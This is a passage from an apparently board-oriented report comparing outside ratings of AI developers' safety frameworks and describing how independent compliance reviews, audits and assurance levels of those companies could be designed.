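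The safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators. SaferAI also gave the institute its underlying evidence, but the reviewers did their own grading. They had information from after Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, and SaferAI's paper did not assess that rewrite. They still judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, but one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

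Only five of the nine companies had published a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not, and got a D- instead of an F partly because they have dedicated safety teams. xAI had published one but got only a D. The reviewers found some of its threat modelling useful but could not identify anyone at xAI with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold.

The reviewers had similar complaints about the leading companies. They objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind has the final say on safety, and that Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. They also found that companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds. On risk assessment, they noted that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations.

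### A rubric and a dormant scorecard

Alaga and colleagues published their grading rubric in 2024, when only a few companies had frameworks. They wrote it for others to use and did not grade any company themselves. It has seven criteria, each graded from A, the gold standard, to F, which is substandard:

| Criterion | What the grader judges |
|---|---|
| Credibility | Whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it |
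| Robustness | Whether it would still do so if some assumptions turned out wrong or conditions changed |
| Feasibility | Whether the company could realistically carry out its commitments |
| Compliance | Whether staff are likely to follow them |
| Empowerment | Whether the people responsible have the resources and independence they need |
| Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand what the company has committed itself to |
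| External scrutiny | Whether outside experts examine the framework and how the company follows it |

"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests three ways to apply its rubric. An organiser could survey experts, commission an audit, or run a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, read each other's reasons and then grade again. An auditor could examine more than the published document, which would help a lot with grading criteria such as compliance and empowerment.

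Stelling and colleagues object that words like "robustness" name a good property without specifying what a company should do to achieve it. Their own criteria are much narrower, so two graders should find it easier to agree on them. But a company could score well on a narrow criterion, such as having capability thresholds, even if it had set those thresholds far too high. A grader using the rubric would have to judge whether the whole plan would keep people safe, which is harder but closer to what directors need to know.

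AI Lab Watch is a website on which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman scored leading AI companies on what they do to prevent catastrophic risks. It covered more than SaferAI's ratings, including safety research as well as the framework. He gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas SaferAI gave the two companies almost the same score. The Future of Life Institute dates the site's latest update to 15 September 2025 and still uses the site's list of companies' safety research. The scores don't reflect Anthropic's third policy or any model released in 2026, so a board should not treat them as current ratings.

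### Where the ideals come from

SaferAI compares companies with a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025, which combines emerging practice in AI with established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Campos also co-wrote the scoring paper, so the same organisation largely wrote the framework and scored companies against it. Stelling and colleagues call the framework aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A score of 34 percent means that, after weighting, a company has written down about a third of what SaferAI thinks a mature industry would, and it doesn't measure how much of the danger the company has dealt with.

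Airlines and nuclear operators learned a lot of their risk management from accidents, and a reasonable objection to borrowing from them is that some of it may not suit a technology that changes every few months. But Stelling and colleagues think AI developers may need to specify more in advance than those industries did, because an AI accident could be irreversible and developers can't safely learn in the same way.

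The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies on reviewers to decide what is good enough, not on a single written ideal. The institute chooses the indicators and gives reviewers a grading scale with absolute standards, so every company could in principle get an A, or an F. It also shows them the EU Code of Practice and some American state laws as background. Some reviewers set a very high bar. Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous", and no company got better than a D+ for existential safety.

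The institute's own views also affect the choice of indicators. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are two of 37 indicators, so they probably don't change many grades, but a director who disagreed with the statement would have reason to give the information sharing grade a little less weight.

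Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify, and some indicators fit such models badly. One of them covers protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard to provide once people have their own copies. But Mistral had also promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, which a company can do even if its models are open, and the reviewers found none.

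Alaga and colleagues set acceptable risk as their ideal, regardless of industry practice, but let graders decide how much risk is acceptable. AI Lab Watch mostly reflects Stein-Perlman's own judgement of what companies should do. Neither provides a figure that a board could use if it has not set its own risk tolerance.

An easier ideal produces much higher scores. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored an earlier set of company safety policies against a list of best practices. They gave Anthropic 82 percent and Amazon 58 percent, compared with 34 and 18 percent from SaferAI. The two groups scored different documents, so the choice of ideal may not explain the whole gap. But if management reports a score of 82 percent from an outside group, directors should ask what a score of 100 percent would have required.

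## How far can a board trust those ratings?

A director at Meta could cite SaferAI's ratings, which put the company about level with Google DeepMind (21 percent to 20), or AI Lab Watch's, which put it far behind (5 percent to 20). The Future of Life Institute's panel also put Google DeepMind clearly ahead. Before a board relies on any of these ratings, it should know why they differ and why they sometimes agree.

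### Why the raters disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from weights. SaferAI gives each of its four dimensions a quarter of the total. Meta beat Google DeepMind on three of them, but Google DeepMind scored 27 percent to Meta's 20 on risk treatment, which covers security and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues don't report totals under other weights, but anyone can work them out from the dimension scores. If risk treatment counts double, the totals become:

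- Meta: (23 + 27 + 2 × 20 + 15) ÷ 5 = 21.0 percent
- Google DeepMind: (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 11) ÷ 5 = 21.6 percent

These totals are this report's calculations from SaferAI's figures, not SaferAI's own results. Google DeepMind ranks first if risk treatment counts for more than about 34 percent of the total and the other dimensions share the rest equally. A director who cares most about safeguards could easily defend that weighting.

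Small discrepancies can change the order too. In the paper's results table OpenAI has 35 percent for governance, but in the discussion it has 39. With the higher figure, OpenAI's total rises to 34.25 percent, exactly the same as Anthropic's. (The peer ceiling is likewise 51 percent in the table and 54 percent in the summary.)

But Google DeepMind leads Meta by at most seven points in any SaferAI dimension, so no weighting of those dimensions could produce AI Lab Watch's 15-point gap. AI Lab Watch also scores things that SaferAI leaves out. Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26 percent and Meta zero for planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon. For sharing information about risks, he gave them 13 percent and zero. Stelling and colleagues say that the ratings complement each other because they measure different things. That seems right, but a director who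 sees only the totals won't know what each rating measures.

Investors have had this problem for years with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies' ratings in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Credit ratings from the big agencies correlate above 0.9. The researchers also split the ESG disagreement into three parts.

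| Source of disagreement | Share in ESG ratings | What it means | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 38% | Raters include different things | AI Lab Watch counts safety research and SaferAI doesn't |
| Measurement | 56% | Raters judge the same thing differently | The Future of Life Institute's panel used SaferAI's four dimensions but put Google DeepMind's framework ahead of Meta's |
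| Weight | 6% | Raters give the same things different importance | Doubling risk treatment puts Google DeepMind ahead of Meta |

For example, one ESG agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by how many leave, and another by how many sue. Nobody has done the same analysis for AI ratings, and there are too few of them to do it well. The panel's reversal of SaferAI's order may also partly reflect differences in weighting or the newer documents the panel had.

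A board can deal with weights fairly easily by choosing its own. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence allowed this in its earlier rating of 42 policies by publishing a spreadsheet that let readers enter different scores and see the totals change. Measurement is harder to deal with, because two competent people can read the same framework and disagree about whether it is any good.

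Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that liked a company overall tended to mark it higher in individual categories. Something similar could happen on the institute's panel, where one reviewer may grade several domains. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains and may well deserve to, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a good impression in one domain influenced the grades in others.

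### Shared evidence

SaferAI and the panel mostly agree about how the companies' frameworks compare. Their ratings put nine of the ten possible pairs of the five leading developers in the same order, all except Meta and Google DeepMind. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the ratings were independent, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators and some of its evidence on frameworks from SaferAI.

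The institute's reviewers did the grading, so they could disagree with SaferAI's judgements, but they were less likely to notice something missing from the evidence. Suppose five reviewers grade a framework, and each one's personal judgement is typically off by half a grade point in either direction. Averaging the five grades cuts the typical error to about 0.22. But if the evidence omits a passage that would have raised every grade by 0.4, the average will be 0.4 too low, and adding reviewers won't correct this.

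SaferAI and the institute also agree on what a framework should contain. If SaferAI's four dimensions leave out something important, both ratings will probably omit it. A board would learn more from a reviewer who started with the company's own test records and had never seen SaferAI's list.

### What the raters cannot see

The institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Stelling and colleagues' ratings have a similar limitation, because they score whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could earn credit for promising outside audits and then choose auditors with too little expertise or independence.

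Companies also break their promises. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. A draft of xAI's framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version came out in August without those thresholds, so someone who read only that version could not know that Grok 4 was over a limit xAI had recently proposed. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) noted that its reviewers had finished scoring in early July and had not considered Grok 4's release.

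Because raters depend on what companies write, they can penalise honesty. Suppose two invented developers, Alder and Birch, both doubt that they would stop training with a competitor close behind. Alder writes in its framework that it "may" pause, while Birch writes that it "will". Alder also tells the institute that its staff used its last model for a month before outside testers had finished. Birch's staff used its last model for two months before the outside tests were done, but Birch leaves that survey question blank.

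SaferAI gives less credit for "may" than for "will", so Birch gets the higher score. The institute's reviewers can mark Alder down for the month it admitted, but they don't know about Birch's two months. Birch could therefore do better on both ratings while taking more risk. OpenAI disclosed that its outside testing came late, and the institute now recommends that it evaluate the risks of internal use before that use begins. The institute could hardly make the same recommendation to a company that hadn't disclosed its late testing.

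Companies have some reasons to be candid. Answering the institute's survey counts in a company's favour. Birch could also be fined in California if it breaks its promise. And reporters sometimes discover what a company has left out. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

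Directors have an advantage over the raters because they can ask for records. A Birch director, for example, could ask for the date outside testing finished.

### When raters agree and are wrong

Agreement among AI ratings will not make them reliable. Before 2008, the three big credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, usually agreed closely, yet all three still rated Lehman Brothers in the A range days before it went bankrupt. They did even worse on mortgage-backed bonds. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83 percent of them.

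The agencies used similar assumptions about house prices, so their agreement was a weak check. Suppose a bond loses money only if two pools of mortgages both fail, and each has a 5 percent chance of failing. If the pools are independent, the chance of a loss is 1 in 400, and three agencies that all assume independence will agree on that figure. But if a fall in house prices would make both pools fail together, the chance is 1 in 20.

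The banks that issued the bonds also paid for the ratings. An agency that was too strict could lose business to a more lenient one, and banks could find out in advance what mix of loans would earn the top grade. AI developers have less of this power over the Future of Life Institute, which picks its own reviewers and screens them for conflicts of interest, though developers can still refuse to give it information. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so its position with G42 is closer to that of the credit agencies.

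Falling house prices exposed the credit rating agencies' mistake within about two years. AI raters have no comparable test, so nobody knows whether a company whose framework scores 34 percent is less likely to cause a disaster than one whose framework scores 20 percent. The ratings could be wrong for a long time before anyone found out.

### Do companies improve after a rating?

Even inaccurate ratings might be worth having if they push companies to be safer. There is some evidence from other industries that ratings can push companies to improve. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred American companies around the time that KLD, which advised ethical investors, began rating more of them on the environment. Companies that got poor ratings later improved more than companies that got better ratings or none. The effect was strongest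 where improvement was cheap or regulators were already watching the industry closely.

Chatterji and Toffel measured improvement by companies' toxic chemical releases, which had to be reported to the government, rather than by KLD's scores. This makes the result more convincing, because a company couldn't cut its reported emissions just by rewriting its environmental policy. AI has no equivalent figure. If a developer revises its framework and its score rises from 20 to 30 percent, outsiders can't tell whether the risk has changed.

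More recent research is less encouraging. In *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Florian Heeb found that changes to companies' ESG ratings by the agency MSCI had no significant effect on how much those companies invested in equipment and buildings. Companies did change some of their practices, but only in governance. That may be the easiest part to change, since a company can set up a committee faster than it can rebuild a factory. AI developers also have the most to copy from one another in governance, so a developer that wanted a better score would probably start there.

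Ratings can also do harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues found in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that hospitals responded partly by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. An AI developer could do something similar by choosing evaluations its model is likely to pass or setting thresholds the model is unlikely to reach.

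It is hard to find a clear case of an AI developer becoming safer because of a rating. Meta is the most promising candidate. In the first AI Safety Index, in December 2024, it came last with an F and 0.65 points, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. By July 2026 it had a D+ and 1.32 points, and its grade for frameworks had risen from an F to a C-. But Meta published its framework in February 2025 because of a promise it had made at the Seoul summit, months before the first index came out. The index's indicators also changed over that period. xAI's score rose from 0.75 in the first index to 1.17 a year later, then fell to 0.65.

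Press coverage seems to have had a clearer effect in one case. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute wrote that OpenAI published it only after media reports about its very restrictive non-disparagement clauses.

Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a plan for existential risk, and the institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) mentioned this in December as a step forward. Seven months later, the July edition still gave Z.ai an F for existential safety and described leaving the matter entirely to the government as "complete passivity". Z.ai may yet publish the plan, but a board should not count it as progress until it does.

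### What a board can still learn

Ratings are most useful for finding what a framework lacks. If SaferAI gives a company zero on a criterion, the company either lacks the practice or hasn't written it down, and management can usually settle which by producing a document. A score of 90 is harder to use, because someone still has to check that the company does what it wrote. In 2009, Chatterji, Toffel and David Levine found a similar difference in KLD's environmental ratings. Companies with more "concerns" later polluted slightly more, but the "strengths" KLD listed did not predict later pollution.

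Directors could immediately raise one gap, the search for unknown risks. Eight of the twelve developers scored zero on committing to look for dangers outside their existing categories, and the other four scored 10 percent. OpenAI used to have such a commitment. In its first framework, it promised a dedicated workstream to find new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. An OpenAI director could ask who does this work now. The answer might be reassuring, since the company may have continued the work after dropping the commitment.

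A comparison with peers is also useful if the board looks at individual criteria rather than totals. Amazon scored 74 percent for describing how it would protect its models from theft, and Meta scored 10 percent. A Meta director could give Amazon's text to the head of security and ask which of those measures Meta already takes. Meta may take most of them. If it doesn't, management will find it hard to claim that nobody in the industry could promise so much. The comparison would not show whether Amazon's measures are strong enough.

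Ratings can also help a board notice when commitments get weaker, but overall grades are bad at this. Anthropic's grade for frameworks rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, even though the company dropped its commitment to pause between those dates. The reviewers sharply criticised that change but may have thought the new outside reviews made up for it. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C over the same period because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. If five reviewers grade each domain, three of them could cause that drop by each lowering one grade from B to B-.

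The written findings are more informative than the grades. Future of Life Institute reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). SaferAI had given Meta 75 percent for its policy on halting development, the best score of the twelve, so a director who quoted that figure in July could have been badly out of date.

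Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework line by line. The older version had a threshold for AI that doubled the rate of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, while the newer one refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The newer version also replaced the names of three internal councils that would govern the process with an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind added new risks in other revisions, so the framework has not simply become weaker. But the company gave no clear reason for making these two passages less specific, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its commitment to pause.

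A board can arrange this comparison itself rather than wait for an outside rater. It can require management to list every commitment that a revision removes or softens, with a reason for each, and ask someone outside the company to score the old and new versions against the same criteria. If directors have to approve the revision, they should get the list and the scores before they vote.

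## How would an independent review of a company's safety process work?

Outside raters mostly read what a company publishes. A reviewer inside the company could read the test records, talk to the testers and check whether the head of safety signed off before or after the release. Homewood and colleagues describe in some detail how a developer could arrange a compliance review, in which such a reviewer checks whether the company follows its own framework.

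They divide the design into six decisions and suggest three versions of each:

| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| What they see | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal procedures and reports, and interviews with staff | Also daily messages, raw test results and the models |
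| How they judge | Directly against the framework's text | Against a short list of controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What outsiders learn | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary report for governments, industry bodies and business customers | A public summary report, with detailed results for those same groups |
| What a failure delays | Nothing | Certain actions, until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
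| When | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues think a leading developer could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious version in its first review. Companies can mix the versions, but some combinations make little sense, such as hiring an evaluation firm to read organisation charts.

### Reviewers and evidence

The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience with compliance work and keeping clients' secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but had never done a compliance review as of May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. Specialist AI audit firms mostly check products built on other companies' models. Law firms are good at interviews, and in many places legal privilege can keep their findings confidential. A board should be wary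 of privilege, however, because it could also help management keep a bad result from the public.

A joint team can cover these gaps. In the biological case, an accountant would find the signature and the date, while someone from an evaluation firm would probably ask how many times the testers asked the model each question. One firm should lead and hire the others, since it can become unclear who is responsible when a company contracts with each separately.

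Homewood and colleagues also advise against a reviewer who sells the company other services, such as model evaluations. This advice is hard to follow when adding an evaluation firm to the review team, because the firms that know a developer's models best may be the ones it already pays to test them. If two suitable firms are available, a board could use one for the tests and the other for the review.

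What evidence the reviewer sees probably matters more than which firm does the review. A reviewer who sees only charts and minutes can confirm that the company has a head of safety, but not that she read the results before signing. Staff interviews and internal reports might reveal that a test allowed only a single attempt. Only a comprehensive review guarantees that the reviewer sees the raw results, and even then the company would pass a compliance review.

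### Turning a sentence into controls

A framework is usually too general to check line by line, so Homewood and colleagues suggest translating it into controls. In their example, a company that wants its safety case to stay accurate after release could name two people to monitor it, review its threat model every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. The reviewer then picks some controls at random and records whether the company carried them out.

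A real commitment is harder to translate. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system that reaches the High threshold "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before deployment. (OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, so this wording may change.) A reviewer could divide the sentence like this:

| Part of the commitment | Possible control | Evidence to request | Is a verdict possible? |
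|---|---|---|---|
| The system reaches High | Staff run every listed test on the version they plan to release, and the Safety Advisory Group records whether it is High | Test logs, version numbers, the group's minutes | Yes, on whether they did this |
| It has safeguards | Every safeguard in the Safeguards Report is switched on in the product | Configuration records and the reviewer's own attempts to get past the safeguards | Yes |
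| The safeguards come before deployment | Leaders approve the safeguards before anyone uses the model for practical work | Dated approvals and access logs | Only if "deployment" has a clear meaning |
| They "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Depends on what "sufficiently" means | Results of attacks on the safeguards, estimates of the remaining risk | No, until someone defines it |

In November 2026 OpenAI used the term "internal deployment" for practical work by its own employees. Suppose staff used a model rated High for a month before its safeguards were ready. One reviewer might call this a breach, and another might think the commitment covers only release to customers. OpenAI could settle the question by adding one sentence on whether the commitment covers internal deployment.

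"Sufficiently" is a bigger problem. Suppose the safeguards stop 98 of every 100 dangerous requests. One reviewer finds this sufficient because the company would ban most attackers before they got far. Another accepts the same evidence but finds it insufficient, because if each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of getting through, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI wrote that its 2025 update strengthened the requirements for sufficiently minimizing risk. A reviewer would start with those requirements but would still need to know how much remaining risk is acceptable.

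Under Homewood and colleagues' design, the company or a firm it hires prepares the controls before the review, so the company has both the opportunity and a motive to choose easy ones. For example, OpenAI's control could be that its leaders recorded a decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The company would then pass whenever its leaders met and recorded that decision, even if the safeguards were inadequate. Directors should therefore compare the controls with the original commitments before the reviewer starts.

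A tougher control might require that ten specialists, each working for 40 hours, fail to get a complete answer to any of 20 dangerous questions. Any competent reviewer could check whether the company met that requirement, but someone would still have to judge whether 40 hours is adequate.

Some commitments are worded so loosely that a company can't break them. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which would have been true whether or not it asked anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend that the company name the conditions under which it must consult experts. Version 3.0 of the policy, as quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, committed Anthropic to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review of its Risk Reports. Anthropic could meet that commitment for years without getting a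 review.

A reviewer who can't reach a verdict can still list every commitment that was too vague to test, as Homewood and colleagues suggest. A safety committee could then require management to rewrite those commitments before the next review.

### After the review

When an auditor finds a material weakness in a company's financial controls, management can't overrule the finding. Homewood and colleagues would give AI developers more freedom, letting them decide in advance which areas are important enough to delay a release and then act only on the findings they agree with. This makes it easier for a developer to agree to a first review, but it leaves the final decision to the people under review. The safety committee could fix this by ruling on disputed findings itself.

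An annual review is also poorly timed for the decisions directors have to make, since a developer may release several models in a year. A review in March may not show whether staff followed the framework for a model released in October. Homewood and colleagues consider reviews triggered by releases or serious incidents. Staff would then follow the framework most carefully just before a release, when it matters most. But companies will resist reviews that might delay a product, and problems could go unnoticed between releases. A full annual review, with a short check of the most important controls before each major release, might be a reasonable compromise.

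Keeping the results private has some precedent. The World Association of Nuclear Operators reviews power plants in confidence, and a plant may announce only that a review took place. Secrecy can make staff more open with the reviewer, but outsiders learn almost nothing about a company's safety from knowing only that it was reviewed.

### Leaks, costs and silence

Reviewers could leak valuable secrets, including model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe the theft of Capital One's customer data as the work of an Amazon insider who noticed a weakness during a compliance review. That case is poor evidence against reviewers, because US prosecutors said a former Amazon engineer had scanned cloud accounts for bad settings on her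 own. The general worry is still reasonable, and companies can reduce the risk by making reviewers read sensitive papers in a supervised room, logging which files they open and giving each person access only to what they need.

A review also costs money and takes staff time. Some of the expense and work is the same regardless of company size, so it takes up a larger share of a small developer's resources. A company can save money by doing its own review first and fixing the problems it finds.

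A reviewer who wants to keep the client is more likely to give false reassurance. A small firm may depend heavily on one developer's fees. A large firm has less to lose from any single client and more reputation to protect, but Arthur Andersen's failure as Enron's auditor shows that these don't always keep a reviewer independent.

Employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Many would lose money if a bad finding delayed a release. Lawyers can add to the pressure, because a record showing that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it.

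Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear legal protection for people who speak. They also suggest paying bonuses for compliance, which seems likely to backfire because an employee whose bonus depends on a clean result has another reason not to mention a problem.

### Four levels of assurance

A director also needs to know how much work lies behind a conclusion. The January 2026 proposal for an "auditor of auditors" includes a scale for this, with four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

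| Level | Duration | Scope | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least | One or more systems, and company practices | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
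| AAL-3, high | Several years | The whole company | Full access to every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The whole company, including its hardware | Everything, with tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

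At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered directly. An AAL-3 conclusion should be very likely to be true, and an AAL-4 conclusion should hold even if a rich and determined company tries to cheat.

The scale's designers recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Those developers might include, for example, any company that produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. The designers consider AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at present, but think AAL-4 might be possible by late 2027 with heavy investment. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

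The invented biological test shows what the extra money might buy. An AAL-1 auditor would run some tests of its own, but could miss an ability that appears only when someone rewords questions and supplies a search tool. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests. If it did only that, it could create false confidence, because repeating the single-attempt test would give another score of about 48 and seem to confirm the result. But AAL-2 also requires the auditor to attack the model in ways the company hadn't tried, and that would probably reveal the problem.

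An accurate audit of one system can also give a misleading picture of the company. A developer might carefully protect its main product while its employees use a stronger model with fewer restrictions. Or it might add a new tool to the product a week after the auditor leaves. Under the proposal, audits would therefore cover the whole company, and their conclusions would lapse when something important changes.

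A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so an AAL-3 auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. The levels also don't supply the criteria for reaching that conclusion, and the scale's designers acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists for frontier AI.

### Judging adequacy without agreed criteria

In May 2025 Homewood and colleagues announced a separate paper by John Lidiard and others on adequacy reviews, but it does not appear to have come out by December 2026. Reviewers can use other methods, such as examining the argument in a company's safety case. OpenAI has adopted safety cases, so a reviewer there should be able to do this.

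The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments (2025) describes how to do this kind of review, which it calls "holistic review". The reviewer follows the argument from the test results to the decision and looks for weak steps. Common ones include treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, leaving out unfavourable results, and assuming that attackers will give up easily.

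In the biological case, the argument would run roughly as follows:

1. The model scored 48 percent.
2. A model that scores below 60 cannot significantly help someone make a biological weapon.
3. Therefore the company can release it with ordinary safeguards.

A good reviewer would question step 2, asking why the figure is 60 and whether an attacker with a search tool would be limited to what the model scored without one. The reviewer might also ask how staff got the 48, but could easily miss the problem if the safety case left out that they asked each question once. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents describe what a company intended, which may differ from what happened. It also describes assessors who test a model with their own methods, and the invented company needed such an assessor. A review of the argument works best alongside these tests.

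Even a sound argument that the risk is "low" leaves open whether it is low enough.

Reviewers can also compare a company with its peers, as ratings based on published documents already do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives 50 percent on one criterion to a framework that promised to publish evaluation materials and consult experts, but not to let outsiders reproduce the results. A reviewer with access to several companies could count how many results outsiders had actually reproduced at each one. If four developers gave their models ten attempts at each biological question and a fifth gave one, the fifth company's directors could ask why. The reviewer would have to keep the other companies anonymous, which is difficult when there are only a handful. Matching its peers also wouldn't show that a company's testing is adequate, since all of them could be testing badly.

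The remaining option is to ask experts for their judgement and report where they disagree. Suppose five experts estimate the added yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and the directors have set their limit at one in 10,000. The estimates are:

- 1 in 50,000
- 1 in 20,000
- 1 in 12,000
- 1 in 2,000
- 1 in 500

Three of the five estimates are below the limit, so it would be accurate to report that most of the panel found the risk acceptable. But the average of the five probabilities is about 1 in 1,900, more than five times the limit, because the most worried expert's estimate is so high. Directors shouldn't automatically use the average either, since one person's bad guess can dominate it. They need to read why the two most worried experts disagreed with the rest. Those two may know of an attack the others hadn't considered, or they may have misunderstood the safeguards.

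None of this would provide the kind of assurance that an accountant gives under ISAE 3000 unless the board first turned its own risk limit and testing rules into suitable criteria, but it could still tell directors a lot. It would also give reviewers some useful practice. Alaga and colleagues point out that regulators may one day have to assess whether frameworks are adequate, and that regulators and other outsiders will need time to develop the skills.

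### How much control should the company keep?

The Frontier Model Forum writes that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes". The paper that proposed the AALs says almost the same thing. A company's own staff know its systems best.

The Forum's account and the auditing proposal differ on who controls the review. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors where appropriate and choose the timing and depth of the assessment. Assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary" for the task. The auditing proposal calls for deep access to non-public information and for auditors who can widen their inquiry when they find something worrying. It would also move away from letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. Part of the difference is due to scope, since the Forum deals mostly with assessments of particular models and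 explicitly leaves out wider AI auditing.

The Forum has good reasons for caution. Few organisations can do this work well and securely, and a biologist checking a weapons test doesn't need the company's training code. But the company usually decides what is necessary, and a reviewer can't ask for a record without knowing it exists. The developer in the biological case could sincerely have thought that a reviewer needed only the questions, the score and the pass mark. The Forum's rule would work better if the reviewer, or the safety committee, had the final say on what is necessary.

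### Terms of engagement

The safety committee can settle many of the review's terms in the contract, before anyone knows the results. It should approve the criteria itself, including the controls for a compliance review and the risk limit for an adequacy review. The contract should state which findings would delay a release. The reviewer should be free to add tests and widen the scope, and should report every commitment that was too vague to judge.

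The contract should name the raw test transcripts, the decision records, and the versions of the model with and without safeguards as materials the reviewer can access, because a promise of "relevant information" leaves room for dispute later. The reviewer should be able to interview staff without their managers present. Staff should not see the reviewer's private test questions or use them in training, or the next model may do well simply because it was trained on them. If the company refuses a request, the reviewer should tell the committee and state in the report how the refusal limited the conclusion.

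The committee should also choose the reviewer, control the fee and be the only body that can end the contract. Anthropic has partly done this by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve reviewers of its Risk Reports. That matters because, in GovAI's view, those reports "still largely rely on self-reporting". Directors should get the findings when management does, and before deciding on a release. Management should be able to correct factual mistakes, but its comments should appear beside the reviewer's conclusions, not replace them.

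The reviewer needs a right to publish at least a summary that states the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusion and any dissent. The company can ask to remove details that would help an attacker. Someone other than management should settle disputes about those cuts, and the reviewer should be able to say publicly if the cuts make the summary misleading. The contract should also cover what happens if the reviewer resigns or is dismissed. When a listed American company changes its auditor, it must announce the change and disclose certain recent disagreements, and the departing auditor writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A safety committee could give its reviewer the right to publish a similar letter.

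## What have outside reviewers examined so far, and on what terms?

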